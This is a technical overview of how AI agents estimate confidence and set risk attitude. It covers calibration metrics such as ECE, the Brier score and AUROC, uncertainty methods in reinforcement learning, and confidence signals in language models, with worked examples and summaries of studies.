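# Computational models of confidence and risk-taking in AI agents

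## Uncertainty, confidence, risk attitude and calibration

Computational models of confidence and risk-taking describe how an artificial agent estimates its chance of being right and uses that estimate to decide how cautiously to act. Much of the vocabulary is older than AI. The account of choice under uncertainty comes from decision theory, and the feedback loops in some designs come from control engineering. Most of the agents are either reinforcement learners or agents that run on a language model.

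### Two kinds of agent

A reinforcement learner improves by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return as the sum of rewards from some point on, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

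G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there onwards. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that a state with a low immediate reward may have a high value because it usually leads to states with high rewards.

In general, a value estimate is an average in units of reward and carries no information about how much outcomes vary. For example, a certain 5 points and a coin flip between 10 and 0 points have the same value. A value estimate is also a confidence estimate only when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discounting, because the expected return is then the probability of success.

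*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) describes a language-model agent as a large language model with two layers of software around it: a harness, which turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back in, and a scaffold, which gives the model access to tools and services such as memory. The system plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats, so a single prompt and reply does not make an agent. This arrangement does not produce a value estimate by default, so researchers have to get a confidence figure some other way. The simplest way is to ask the model to state a probability or confidence class, which is called its verbal confidence.

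### Confidence, risk attitude and exploration

Confidence is an agent's estimate of the probability that its answer is correct or that its task will succeed. An agent can be uncertain because it lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) or because the world is partly random (aleatoric uncertainty). More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but cannot remove aleatoric uncertainty.

A slot machine that pays out half the time illustrates both uncertainty about the payout rate and the randomness of each pull. Murphy describes an agent that keeps a probability distribution over the machine's unknown payout rate and updates it after every pull. If the agent starts with every rate equally likely, the distribution has a standard deviation of 0.29. Five wins and five losses reduce it to 0.14, and 500 of each reduce it to below 0.02. By then the agent has little left to learn about the payout rate,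 but it still can't predict the next pull better than chance. A confidence of 50% can therefore mean either that the agent knows little about the machine or that it knows the machine pays out about half the time.

Risk attitude is a preference, not a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) divides expected utility theory, the prevailing account of rational choice, into a probability for each event, a utility for each consequence, and a norm that combines them by multiplying each utility by its probability and adding the results. The probabilities represent the agent's confidence, while risk attitude concerns how the agent ranks spreads of outcomes once those probabilities are fixed.

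One way to measure risk attitude is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that an agent values the same as a gamble. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered language models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. A risk-neutral agent switches to the sure amount at about 10 tokens, a risk-averse agent at a lower amount, and a risk-seeking agent at a higher one. Among OpenAI's full-size models, GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57 and the later GPT-5.1 had one of 9.29. Newer models were generally closer to risk-neutral, though Claude Opus 5 remained more risk-averse.

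But a low certainty equivalent could mean either that the agent dislikes spread or that it has little use for extra tokens. An agent that values x tokens at √x and maximises expected utility will accept 5 sure tokens in place of the gamble, because ½√20 = √5. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate these explanations. They argue that a model which maximises the number of tokens gives strong evidence of risk neutrality. That seems right, but the explanation remains unclear for models whose certainty equivalents are well below 10.

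Designers of reinforcement learners can also set an agent's risk attitude directly, often by using conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes, where α is the agent's risk level. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average. At α = 0.1, the agent ranks its options by their average return in the worst tenth of outcomes, which makes it much more cautious.

It is hard to tell from a single choice whether an agent is overconfident or risk-seeking. If an agent can either take 5 points for certain or attempt a task that pays 10 on success and nothing on failure, and it succeeds at such tasks 40% of the time, the attempt is worth 4 points on average. A risk-neutral agent with an accurate estimate declines, but an overconfident one that puts its chance at 80% expects 8 points and makes the attempt. A risk-seeking agent that correctly estimates its chance at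 40% may also make the attempt, because it will give up a point on average for a chance at 10. Correcting the estimate would stop the overconfident agent but would not change the risk-seeking agent's choice. A lottery with stated odds would distinguish them, because the overconfident agent would take the sure 5 over a stated 40% chance of 10, while a risk-seeking agent that attempted the task would still gamble.

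An agent may also accept an expected loss in order to explore, which means choosing an action partly to learn from it. If the agent will meet this kind of task a hundred more times and does not yet know how often it succeeds, what it learns may be worth losing a point on average now. Some exploration rules ignore uncertainty. Under the ε-greedy rule, which Murphy gives as a simple heuristic, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value with probability 1 − ε and a random action otherwise. With two actions and ε = 0.1, it picks the action with the lower estimate 5% of the time, whether the estimates are 5.1 and 4.9 or 9 and 1.

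Experimenters have measured the effects of belief and preference separately in people. Kuroda, Takahashi and Kameda (2023), in *Majority rule can help solve difficult tasks*, had 63 participants judge the average tilt of a series of striped patches. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on their own answer or on a group's majority vote, which was the safer option for most people on hard trials. A separate gambling task measured each person's risk preference, and the experimenters defined overconfidence as subjective minus objective accuracy. Both estimated effects were towards relying on one's own answer, but only the effect of overconfidence was clearly above zero (0.79, 95% interval 0.31 to 1.27, against 0.45, 95% interval −0.03 to 0.97, for risk preference).

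In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) also tried to separate risk attitude from perceived danger, using six language models. Each model flew a simulated drone, triaged patients and managed a portfolio. In every task the model rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted its decisions into five grades from cautious to aggressive. They then fitted a curve relating decisions to rated danger. The curve's height measures risk attitude because it compares decisions at the same rated danger, and its slope measures how strongly decisions change as rated danger rises. Five of the six models kept the same order of boldness across all three tasks. Grok 4 was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two.

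The method is sound in principle but weaker in the drone task, where the model rated the danger only after the flight had ended. The rating may therefore reflect how the flight went instead of the belief that guided the flight.

### Scoring a confidence estimate

An agent is well calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies: of the things it gives 80%, about 80% happen. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, measure departures from this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps in proportion to the number of answers in each:

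ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

The absolute value doesn't show the direction of the error, so they also report overconfidence, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. Across eleven models and six question sets, confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. However, errors in different directions can cancel out in this measure. When the same models guessed a person's age at death, they estimated a 34.2% chance of being within one year, when the true chance was 9.6%. For being within twenty years, they estimated 80.5%, when the true chance was 92.0%. Averaging over such hard and easy questions would make the models look better calibrated than they are on either kind.

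Discrimination is a separate property: how well confidence separates successes from failures, whatever its average level. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often one would win a bet that a randomly drawn correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. Ties count as half a win, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Psychologists who study how well people judge their own answers turned to the same family of measures because ordinary correlation coefficients are vulnerable to response biases, as *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) explains.

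The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, the ability to rank successes above failures. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower is better. An agent that gives 80% for every task but succeeds at 40% of them has a Brier score of 0.4 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.6 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.40. If it gave 40% every time, its score would be 0.24 and its average calibration would be perfect. Its AUROC would be 0.5 in both cases, because it gives every task the same probability.

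Now suppose that half the tasks are easy, with a 70% success rate, and half are hard, with a 10% success rate. Overall success is still 40%, but here an agent's confidence can discriminate between tasks it is more and less likely to complete.

| What the agent reports | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 40% on every task | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
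| 70% on easy tasks, 10% on hard ones | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 95% on easy tasks, 85% on hard ones | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.81 |

The agent that reports 95% and 85% has the worst calibration in the table, but its numbers are still more useful for sorting tasks than a flat 40%. Reading its 95% as 70% and its 85% as 10% would fully correct its calibration. No remapping of the flat 40% could distinguish between tasks, because it is the same number for every task.

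As *EpiCaR* (2026) notes, the Brier score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. The uncertainty term depends only on the success rate. For an agent that succeeds on 40% of its tasks, it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Miscalibration adds to this, and resolution (how far success rates differ between the agent's confidence groups) subtracts from it. If the agent always reports 80%, miscalibration adds 0.16. If it correctly reports 70% on half its tasks and 10% on the other half, resolution subtracts 0.09.

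Another objection to ECE, noted in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), is that it is not a proper scoring rule. Under a proper rule, an agent gets its best expected score by reporting its actual estimate. The Brier score is proper because, if the true probability is p and the agent reports q, the expected score p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² is smallest at q = p. ECE does not give agents this incentive, since an agent can reach zero by reporting its overall success rate every time and ignoring what it can tell about individual tasks. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) therefore interprets ECE together with the Brier score and AUROC.

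The same caution applies to claims of improved calibration. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some coding agents predicted 77% success and achieved 22%. They point out that when success rates are low, lowering every estimate by the same amount automatically improves calibration but adds no information about which attempts will fail.

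### Controllers

Some designs add a state-based controller, a component that keeps an internal variable z, updates it from experience, and uses it to set how the agent learns or acts. In every case, the controller updates z from an incoming signal, z′ = f(z, signal), and then computes the setting from the new value, setting = g(z′).

In a thermostat, the signal is a temperature reading, the state is a running average of recent readings, and the setting is whether the heating is on. An agent's controller might instead keep a running average of the agent's recent successes, giving each new result a weight of 0.1, and hand tasks to a person whenever the average drops below 0.3. If the average starts at 0.5, it takes five failures in a row to cross that threshold (0.5 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.295). With a weight of 0.5, a single failure would be enough, so the controller would react faster but might also hand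 over tasks because of one unlucky result.

A state-based controller, in the narrow sense used here, adjusts the agent's own settings, such as its risk level or how often it explores. Control theory uses "controller" more broadly. Murphy notes that control theorists call the whole agent the controller and its environment the plant. Any reinforcement learner may also keep an internal state that summarises what it has observed. A state-based controller in the narrow sense can only be as good as its signal, so one that relies on miscalibrated confidence has the same problem as a thermostat mounted above a radiator, which precisely regulates the wrong temperature.

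### Three tests

An evaluator can put three questions to any of these agents:

1. **Is the estimate calibrated?** The evaluator compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies, on tasks like those the agent will face, and checks discrimination alongside.
2. **Does the action follow from the estimate and the stakes?** Abstention, which means declining to answer or act or handing the decision to someone else, should become more common as confidence falls or as mistakes become more costly. With access to a language model's internals, researchers can also use activation steering: they add a chosen direction to the model's internal activity and see whether its decisions change.
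3. **Does the realised rate of bad outcomes match the intended one?** If an operator set the agent to fail at no more than one attempt in ten, someone has to count the failures.

An agent can act consistently with its confidence estimates even when those estimates are wrong. Suppose success earns 1 point, failure loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, so a risk-neutral agent should attempt a task only when its confidence exceeds 75%. An agent that always reports 80% confidence but succeeds at only 40% of tasks will attempt everything, as its estimate implies. It expects to gain 0.2 points per task but loses 1.4 on average. An overconfident agent can also hit its target failure rate if its confidence threshold is too strict, because the two errors offset each other, but it will miss the target once the mix of tasks changes.

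## How reinforcement learners estimate what they do not know

When success is worth 1 and failure 0, a value estimate is also a confidence estimate. *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (Wispinski, Stone and colleagues, 2026) compares one such estimate with people's confidence ratings. The researchers trained ten agents to judge whether a cloud of noisy dots was drifting left or right and to answer by moving a simulated arm to one of two targets. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one earned nothing, apart from a tiny reward for reaching forward. Each agent was a recurrent network, which carries information over from one video frame to the next. One output, the actor, controlled the arm, and another, the critic, estimated the return. Thirteen people did a similar task and, after each answer, marked their confidence on a line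 from 0 to 100%.

The critic's output just before the arm touched a target was higher on easy trials than on hard ones, in a pattern that closely resembled the human ratings. Nobody had trained the agents to report confidence, so learning to predict reward seems to be enough to produce a signal similar to confidence.

The study doesn't establish much more than that. It compares two plots in the main text, with no measure of fit or calibration. Accuracy rises as the task gets easier, so any estimate that tracked accuracy even loosely would show the same pattern. A stricter test would hold difficulty fixed and check whether the critic's output was higher on the trials the agent got right. Resembling people also doesn't guarantee calibration, because people can be overconfident. After training, only the actor moved the arm, so the study doesn't show an agent acting on its confidence.

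Suppose an agent has tried action A a thousand times and always received 5 points. It has also tried B a thousand times, receiving 0 or 10 points about equally often, and has never tried C. The agent might estimate the value of all three at 5, although B's outcomes are random (aleatoric uncertainty) and C's value is a guess (epistemic uncertainty). Designers have several ways to tell these cases apart.

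### Disagreement among value networks

An ensemble consists of several value networks that start from different random weights and all learn from the agent's experience. Each network estimates the value of taking a given action in a given state. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training method, temporal difference learning. It moves each network's estimate towards r + γQ(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value that the same network assigns to the next state and action. The mean of the networks' estimates serves as the value and their variance as the uncertainty. Training brings the estimates closer together where data are plentiful, but elsewhere they still depend on the random starting weights.

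Here is how five networks might value the three actions, along with a fourth, D, that the agent has also never tried:

| Action | Five estimates | Mean | Standard deviation | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always pays 5 | 4.9, 5.0, 5.0, 5.0, 5.1 | 5.0 | 0.06 | 5 |
| B: pays 0 or 10 | 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 | 5.0 | 0.14 | 5 |
| C: never tried | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3 |
| D: never tried | 7.9, 8.0, 8.0, 8.0, 8.1 | 8.0 | 0.06 | 3 |

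The spread is large for C and small for B, because every network is estimating B's average and a thousand tries are enough to find it. Ensemble spread therefore mainly captures epistemic uncertainty. However, *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that in practice ensemble estimates typically contain both kinds of uncertainty. If the agent had tried B only ten times, for example, networks that trained on those results in different orders could give quite different estimates because of the coin flips.

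An ensemble of value networks also captures uncertainty about later states. If the networks' estimates for an unfamiliar state have a standard deviation of 2 and γ is 0.9, their targets for the state before it have a standard deviation of 1.8, even if the agent knows that earlier state well. Zanger and colleagues showed this on a chain of states where the data covered only one of two actions. An ensemble of 128 networks was most uncertain near the start of the chain, where a policy still had many chances to take the unexplored action. This is harder in larger problems, and *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) identifies practical difficulties in representing and propagating this uncertainty with deep networks.

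Action D shows the most serious failure. The networks all estimate its value at 8, but the true average is 3. An agent that picks the action with the highest mean will choose D, and the spread of the estimates will not reveal the error. This can happen because networks with the same design and data may extrapolate in the same way. The error matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try D to find out its true value. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that a simple ensemble has very little diversity in practice, so it underestimates uncertainty and makes the agent more prone to take unfamiliar actions.

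*Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021) links low variance among an ensemble's estimates for unfamiliar actions to the networks' gradients. If every network's estimate rises at the same rate when an action moves away from the data, the estimates stay close together. Adding networks helps, but the method needed 500 of them to learn stably on one simulated hopping task.

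### Random network distillation

Random network distillation needs only two networks, one of which never trains. Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, write its uncertainty signal as

u(s) = ||f(s) − g(s)||²

Here f is a network with fixed random weights, and g is trained to copy f's output on the states the agent visits. If f turns a familiar state into (0.4, −1.1) and g gives (0.5, −0.9), the error is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. On an unfamiliar state where f gives the same output, g might give (−0.6, 0.2), for an error of 2.69. The outputs of f are arbitrary targets, and g matches them well only on the kinds of states where it has been trained.

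The error therefore measures epistemic uncertainty without using the reward. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that for infinitely wide networks, the expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble, up to a constant factor. In that limit, ensemble variance depends on the inputs the networks trained on but not on the answers they learned, so a network that never sees a reward can reproduce it. The proof covers ordinary prediction but not training with the temporal difference targets that value networks use. In a small simulation, the two quantities grew closer as the networks got wider, but how they relate at finite width remains an open question.

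The size of the error depends on how the designer scales the random network's outputs, so an error of 0.05 does not mean a 5% chance of anything. Schubert and colleagues divide the error by its running average before they convert it into a risk level. This keeps the signal in a steady range, but it still isn't an estimate of how often the agent will fail.

Noise can also mislead an agent that seeks out novelty. If the novelty signal is the error in predicting the next frame, it never falls on a screen of random static, and the agent may keep watching. Random network distillation removes one cause of this, since f always gives the same output for the same input. However, every frame of static is a new input, so the error can stay high, and the agent can keep watching frames that contain no information about the task, until g has learned to copy f on static in general.

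Another limitation is that u(s) covers only the current state and ignores unfamiliar states further ahead. To address this, Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues construct a reward from the fixed network, f(s, a) − γf(s′, a′), and train g to predict the resulting return. The correct value function for that reward is f by construction, but g can recover it only if the data cover the states the policy leads to. The remaining error therefore reflects uncertainty about the long run. On gridworld problems where agents had to reject tasks they could not perform, this method did as well as large ensembles with much less computation.

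### Learned return distributions

Neither method reveals much about B, whose value is well known but whose outcomes vary. Distributional reinforcement learning addresses this by learning the whole distribution of returns. Its underlying rule, given in *DRL-ORA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023), is that the random return Z(s, a) has the same distribution as R(s, a) + γZ(s′, a′), the immediate reward plus the discounted random return from the next state.

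A learner can store such a distribution as a list of quantiles. The quantile at level τ is the return that outcomes fall below with probability τ. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the learning rule, a form of quantile regression. The algorithm compares each stored quantile with a target return. If the target is higher, the quantile moves up by τ times the learning rate. If the target is lower, it moves down by (1 − τ) times the learning rate. The 10% quantile therefore moves up by 0.1 of a step or down by 0.9. It settles where a tenth of the targets fall below it, because the upward and downward movements then cancel on average (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9). With ten quantiles, B would end up with five near 0 and five near 10.

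An implicit quantile network takes any level τ from 0 to 1 as an additional input and returns the matching quantile. Averaging its output over levels drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 gives the ordinary value, and drawing the levels from 0 to α instead gives the CVaR at risk level α.

These quantiles are meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty. But the network also returns a full set of quantiles for C, which depend on its starting weights and on what it has generalised from other actions. The output gives no indication that their spread is a guess. Gan and colleagues point out that even with plentiful data, the quantiles in finite environments converge to a limit that may differ from the true distribution.

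Learned quantiles can also become inaccurate when the environment changes. Schubert and colleagues built a gridworld in which an agent must cross a gap in a field of lava while wind sometimes turns it round. They computed the return distribution for a light south wind that turned the agent 25% of the time, then ran 100 episodes at each of several CVaR risk levels. No agent fell into the lava under the original wind. Depending on the risk level, the failure rate was 4% to 7% with a stronger south wind, 22% to 33% with a light north wind, and 34% to 49% with a light east wind.

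The best risk level was 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9 in the three new conditions, respectively. That ranking is uncertain, because a failure rate near 40% has a standard error of about five percentage points over 100 episodes. It is much clearer that no fixed risk level compensated for the new conditions, since every level used the same outdated quantiles. Distillation error, u(s), might not have revealed the change either, because a square looks the same whichever way the wind blows. It would rise only if the wind carried the agent somewhere unfamiliar.

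### Explicit Bayesian beliefs

The slot-machine player, whose belief about the payout rate narrowed with every pull, was a Bayesian agent, and the belief it started from is called its prior. To extend this to many states, the designer must also say how strongly a result in one state bears on the value of another. A Gaussian process does this with a table of correlations. In the simplest case, with one exact observation y and the same prior mean μ₀ and variance v in both states, the general formulas that Zanger, Wu and colleagues use reduce to

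new mean = μ₀ + c(y − μ₀)
new variance = v(1 − c²)

where c is the correlation between the two states' values. Say the prior mean is 5, the prior standard deviation is 2, and the agent observes a value of 8. For a very similar state (c = 0.9), the mean rises to 7.7 and the standard deviation falls to 0.87. For a very different one (c = 0.1), they barely move, to 5.3 and 1.99.

This belief captures epistemic uncertainty, and the designer can add a separate noise term for aleatoric uncertainty. The belief is a probability distribution, unlike distillation error, so an agent can use it to calculate the chance that a value lies below some limit. Bayes-adaptive models also account for how the belief will change when they plan. However, the accuracy of these probabilities depends on the prior. The observation y does not appear in the variance formula, so a surprising result narrows the belief as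 much as an expected one. If the designer sets c too high, the agent will be overconfident about states it has never visited.

Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues explain that exact Bayesian updating is generally intractable and that temporal difference learning complicates the theoretical guarantees. Ensembles are a common substitute, but according to *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), their uncertainty estimates rarely have coverage as good as a Gaussian process's. In that paper's experiments, which used ensembles to model the environment's dynamics, adding networks beyond ten brought no appreciable gain.

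### Tests of coverage

A 90% interval has the right coverage if it contains the outcome 90% of the time. Few researchers have checked the coverage of reinforcement learners' intervals. *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the statistical foundations of quantile methods relatively underdeveloped. The most direct recent tests are of return distributions and of ensembles that predict a robot's next state, so the coverage of value-network ensembles is still largely unmeasured.

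In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested a publicly released ensemble of five predictors for a four-legged robot. Only 16% of errors fell within one predicted standard deviation for predictions one step ahead, and 4.6% over 100 steps, compared with the 68% expected if the errors followed a bell curve with that standard deviation. The spread still ranked the errors very well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps.

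Part of the shortfall comes from the design. The five members share 89% of their parameters. The software also feeds their average prediction back to all of them at every step, which stops their differences from building up. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage over 100 steps rose to 33%. Five fully independent networks reached 60% under the same procedure, though on only four test trajectories. These results come from one robot with one gait, and the factors could be quite different in other settings.

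*UNIQ* (2026), a paper on offline reinforcement learning, describes deep ensembles as well calibrated but adds that the scale of their spread depends on the task. Singh's results fit the point about scale better than the one about calibration. An agent that explores wherever its networks disagree most needs only the ranking of its uncertainty estimates, and *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* reports that even biased estimates help. The scale also matters for an agent with a limit on how often it may fail.

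Gan and colleagues tested 90% intervals for an agent's return, taken directly from learned quantiles, in two simulated environments with 50 repetitions each. The intervals contained the true return less than 90% of the time, whether or not the agent kept to the policy that produced its data. When they set the width of the intervals from errors on held-out data, coverage came close to 90%. *Echoes of Socratic Doubt* (2024) cautions that coverage guarantees of this type may fail in reinforcement learning, because they assume that new data resemble the old.

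*When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) tested whether learned distributions correctly identify the riskier of two actions. The audit covered 33 training runs on simplified Atari games, with three algorithms, including implicit quantile networks. Prasad scored the two highest-valued actions in a state by the average distance between their quantiles minus the difference between their means. Actions A and B would score 5 − 0 = 5, because B is better in good outcomes and worse in bad ones. An action that always returns 6 would score 1 − 1 = 0 against A, because it is better in every outcome and so involves no trade-off.

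Prasad then restarted the game from saved copies of each state and played it out 2,000 times for each action. For agents with a fixed set of quantiles, the playouts refuted 84% of the largest predicted trade-offs in Breakout, 84% in Seaquest and 66% in Asterix. Some of the refuted trade-offs in Breakout came from states where the ball was already lost. Every playout from those states gave the same return, but the agent still predicted a wide range of returns.

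The refutation rates partly reflect selection, because the largest predictions are likely to contain the largest errors. When Prasad shuffled the predictions among the states, the playouts refuted 81% of the largest ones, compared with 79% before shuffling. The correlation between predicted and actual trade-offs is more informative, and it was close to zero in all three games. The audit confirmed no trade-offs in 1,617 states across the three algorithms.

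Prasad accepts the objection that these games may contain hardly any real trade-offs, and tested the audit on a simple corridor where the agent chose between a sure reward and a gamble with visible stakes and the same average reward. The audit confirmed 97% of the predicted trade-offs, and their correlation with the true ones was 0.92. Quantile learning can evidently recover risk that is large and easy to see. Where there is little risk, the learned spread seems to come mostly from the training process.

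This affected decisions differently across games. Among the flagged states in Breakout where one action was measurably safer, choosing by CVaR at α = 0.1 picked the safer action 81% of the time, compared with 44% when choosing by the mean. In Seaquest, CVaR picked the safer action 34% of the time and the mean 63%. These figures come from only 27 states in Breakout and 35 in Seaquest. Prasad found no way to tell in advance whether CVaR would help or hurt in a given game. Averaging five agents' quantiles reduced the number of false trade-offs but did not raise the correlation much above zero.

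Recalibration worked much better on Singh's ensemble than on Prasad's agents. Singh multiplied the spread by a separate factor for each prediction length, which brought the share of errors within one standard deviation close to the expected 68% on the released model. Over 100 steps, however, only 84% of errors fell within two standard deviations, where 95% should. Rescaling helped this much because the ranking was already good. Prasad fitted the best order-preserving correction to the predicted trade-offs. On the Atari-style games, this reduced false trade-offs only by shrinking the largest predictions to between 12% and 22% of their size, after which the agents predicted no real trade-offs either.

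## How language models represent confidence

A language model produces only a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and has no value estimate like a reinforcement learner's from which to derive confidence. A likely next token isn't necessarily part of a correct answer. Researchers estimate the model's confidence by reading the token probabilities, comparing repeated answers to the same question, asking the model how confident it is, or training a small predictor on its internal activity.

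### Token probabilities

On a multiple-choice question, the model gives each option's label a score z, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of the chosen option serves as the confidence figure. It is often far too high, and the usual correction is temperature scaling. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, divide every score by a constant T first:

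confidence = exp(z_chosen / T) / Σ exp(zᵢ / T)

Researchers choose the temperature, T, that gives the lowest expected calibration error on a separate set of questions with known answers. If the chosen option scores 7 and the others score 2, 1 and 0, confidence is 99% at T = 1 and 52% at T = 5.

Temperature scaling never changes which option comes first, but with more than two options it can change which of two answers to different questions has the higher confidence. AUROC is therefore only approximately unaffected by scaling, though Kumaran, Daw and colleagues treat it as unaffected. For example, at T = 1, an answer with one rival 4 points behind and the rest far behind gets 98% confidence, and an answer with three rivals 6 points behind gets 99%. At T = 5, the first gets 69% and the second gets 53%.

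Written answers usually span several tokens. Multiplying the token probabilities would penalise long answers, so in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) use the geometric mean of the probabilities. For tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, the product is 0.49 and the geometric mean is 0.79.

Kim and Kang found that this token score depends heavily on the text before the answer. They tested five small open models on four question sets, keeping each answer and its verbal confidence fixed. When they measured the token score after the bare question, it averaged 0.15 and had an AUROC of 0.57. When they measured it after the prompt that had produced the answer, it averaged 0.73 and had an AUROC of 0.76. Verbal confidence had an AUROC of 0.70 throughout, so it did better than the token score in the first case and worse in the second. The better method clearly changed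 in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction. One likely reason is that a model given only a question tends to answer in a full sentence, which makes a short answer improbable even when it is right.

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, which creates another problem for measuring confidence by the probability of an answer label. Michael and colleagues point out that once the model has named option C in its working, the label C is very likely to follow, so its probability mostly reflects what the model has just written.

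In 2024, researchers looking for the parts of a model that set these probabilities described confidence-regulation neurons, which sharpen or flatten the whole distribution over next tokens while barely changing how the tokens rank. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing three of these neurons from GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy of its predictions (a measure of how spread out they are) by over 3% but changed its prediction error by only 0.1%. The neurons don't seem to explain how post-training changes a model's confidence, because *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same ones, with similar properties, before and after post-training.

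### Agreement among repeated samples

A model that gives the same answer all ten times it is asked a question is, in one sense, more certain than a model that gives five different answers. The simplest measure of this consistency is the share of samples that match the most common answer. This works well enough for short answers, but longer answers can have the same meaning in different words.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, deals with this by grouping answers by meaning. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the steps. A second model checks pairs of answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. The share of samples in group k is pₖ, and the entropy is

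H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

If ten sampled answers are grouped by meaning into sets of seven, two and one, their entropy H is 0.80. If all ten have the same meaning, H is 0. Without the grouping, ten differently worded versions of the same answer would have an entropy of 2.30, the maximum for ten samples.

The main drawback of semantic entropy is the computation it requires. According to *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), it takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as a single answer, and researchers have since trained probes to approximate it from the model's internal activity in one pass. Semantic entropy also measures consistency, not correctness. A model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it every time, and a question with many right answers can produce high entropy without any error.

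### Verbal confidence

Researchers can ask a model how confident it is even when the company does not expose token probabilities, but the timing of the question matters. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues studied P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer to a question, made without reference to any particular answer. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) summarises their results as showing that models could assess their own knowledge, but imperfectly. *CALIBER* (2026) applies a similar distinction to reasoning models by asking for their confidence before and after they reason. For example, a model that solves a type of problem 60% of the time should report 60% confidence beforehand, but it might reasonably report 95% after finding an answer that passes a check.

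The confidence levels that models state are often too coarse to be useful. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time under a simple prompt, whether or not they are right. Michael and colleagues found that 91% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% for reasoning models. Researchers can recover finer differences from the probabilities the model assigns to the digits it could state. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does this for the first digit after "0.", taking the midpoint of each digit's range and weighting it by that digit's probability. If the model gives 9 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, its confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.91.

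In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found evidence, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B, that a model assesses its answer before it is asked for a confidence rating and retrieves the result when asked. They took the internal activity at the line break just after a low-confidence answer and inserted it at the same point after a high-confidence answer. This lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer had not changed, and the reverse swap raised it. The effect at the line break peaked around layer 26, while at the point where the model states its rating, the effect appeared only in later layers. The stored signal also explained much of the variation in ratings that token probabilities did not, so verbal confidence is not simply the token probability put into words.

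### Probes of internal activity

A probe is a simple predictor, usually linear, that researchers train on a model's internal activity. They record the activity while the model handles questions with known answers, then fit a weight for each of the activity's thousands of dimensions. The weights define a direction, and the further the model's activity on a new question lies along it, the higher the predicted chance that it answers correctly.

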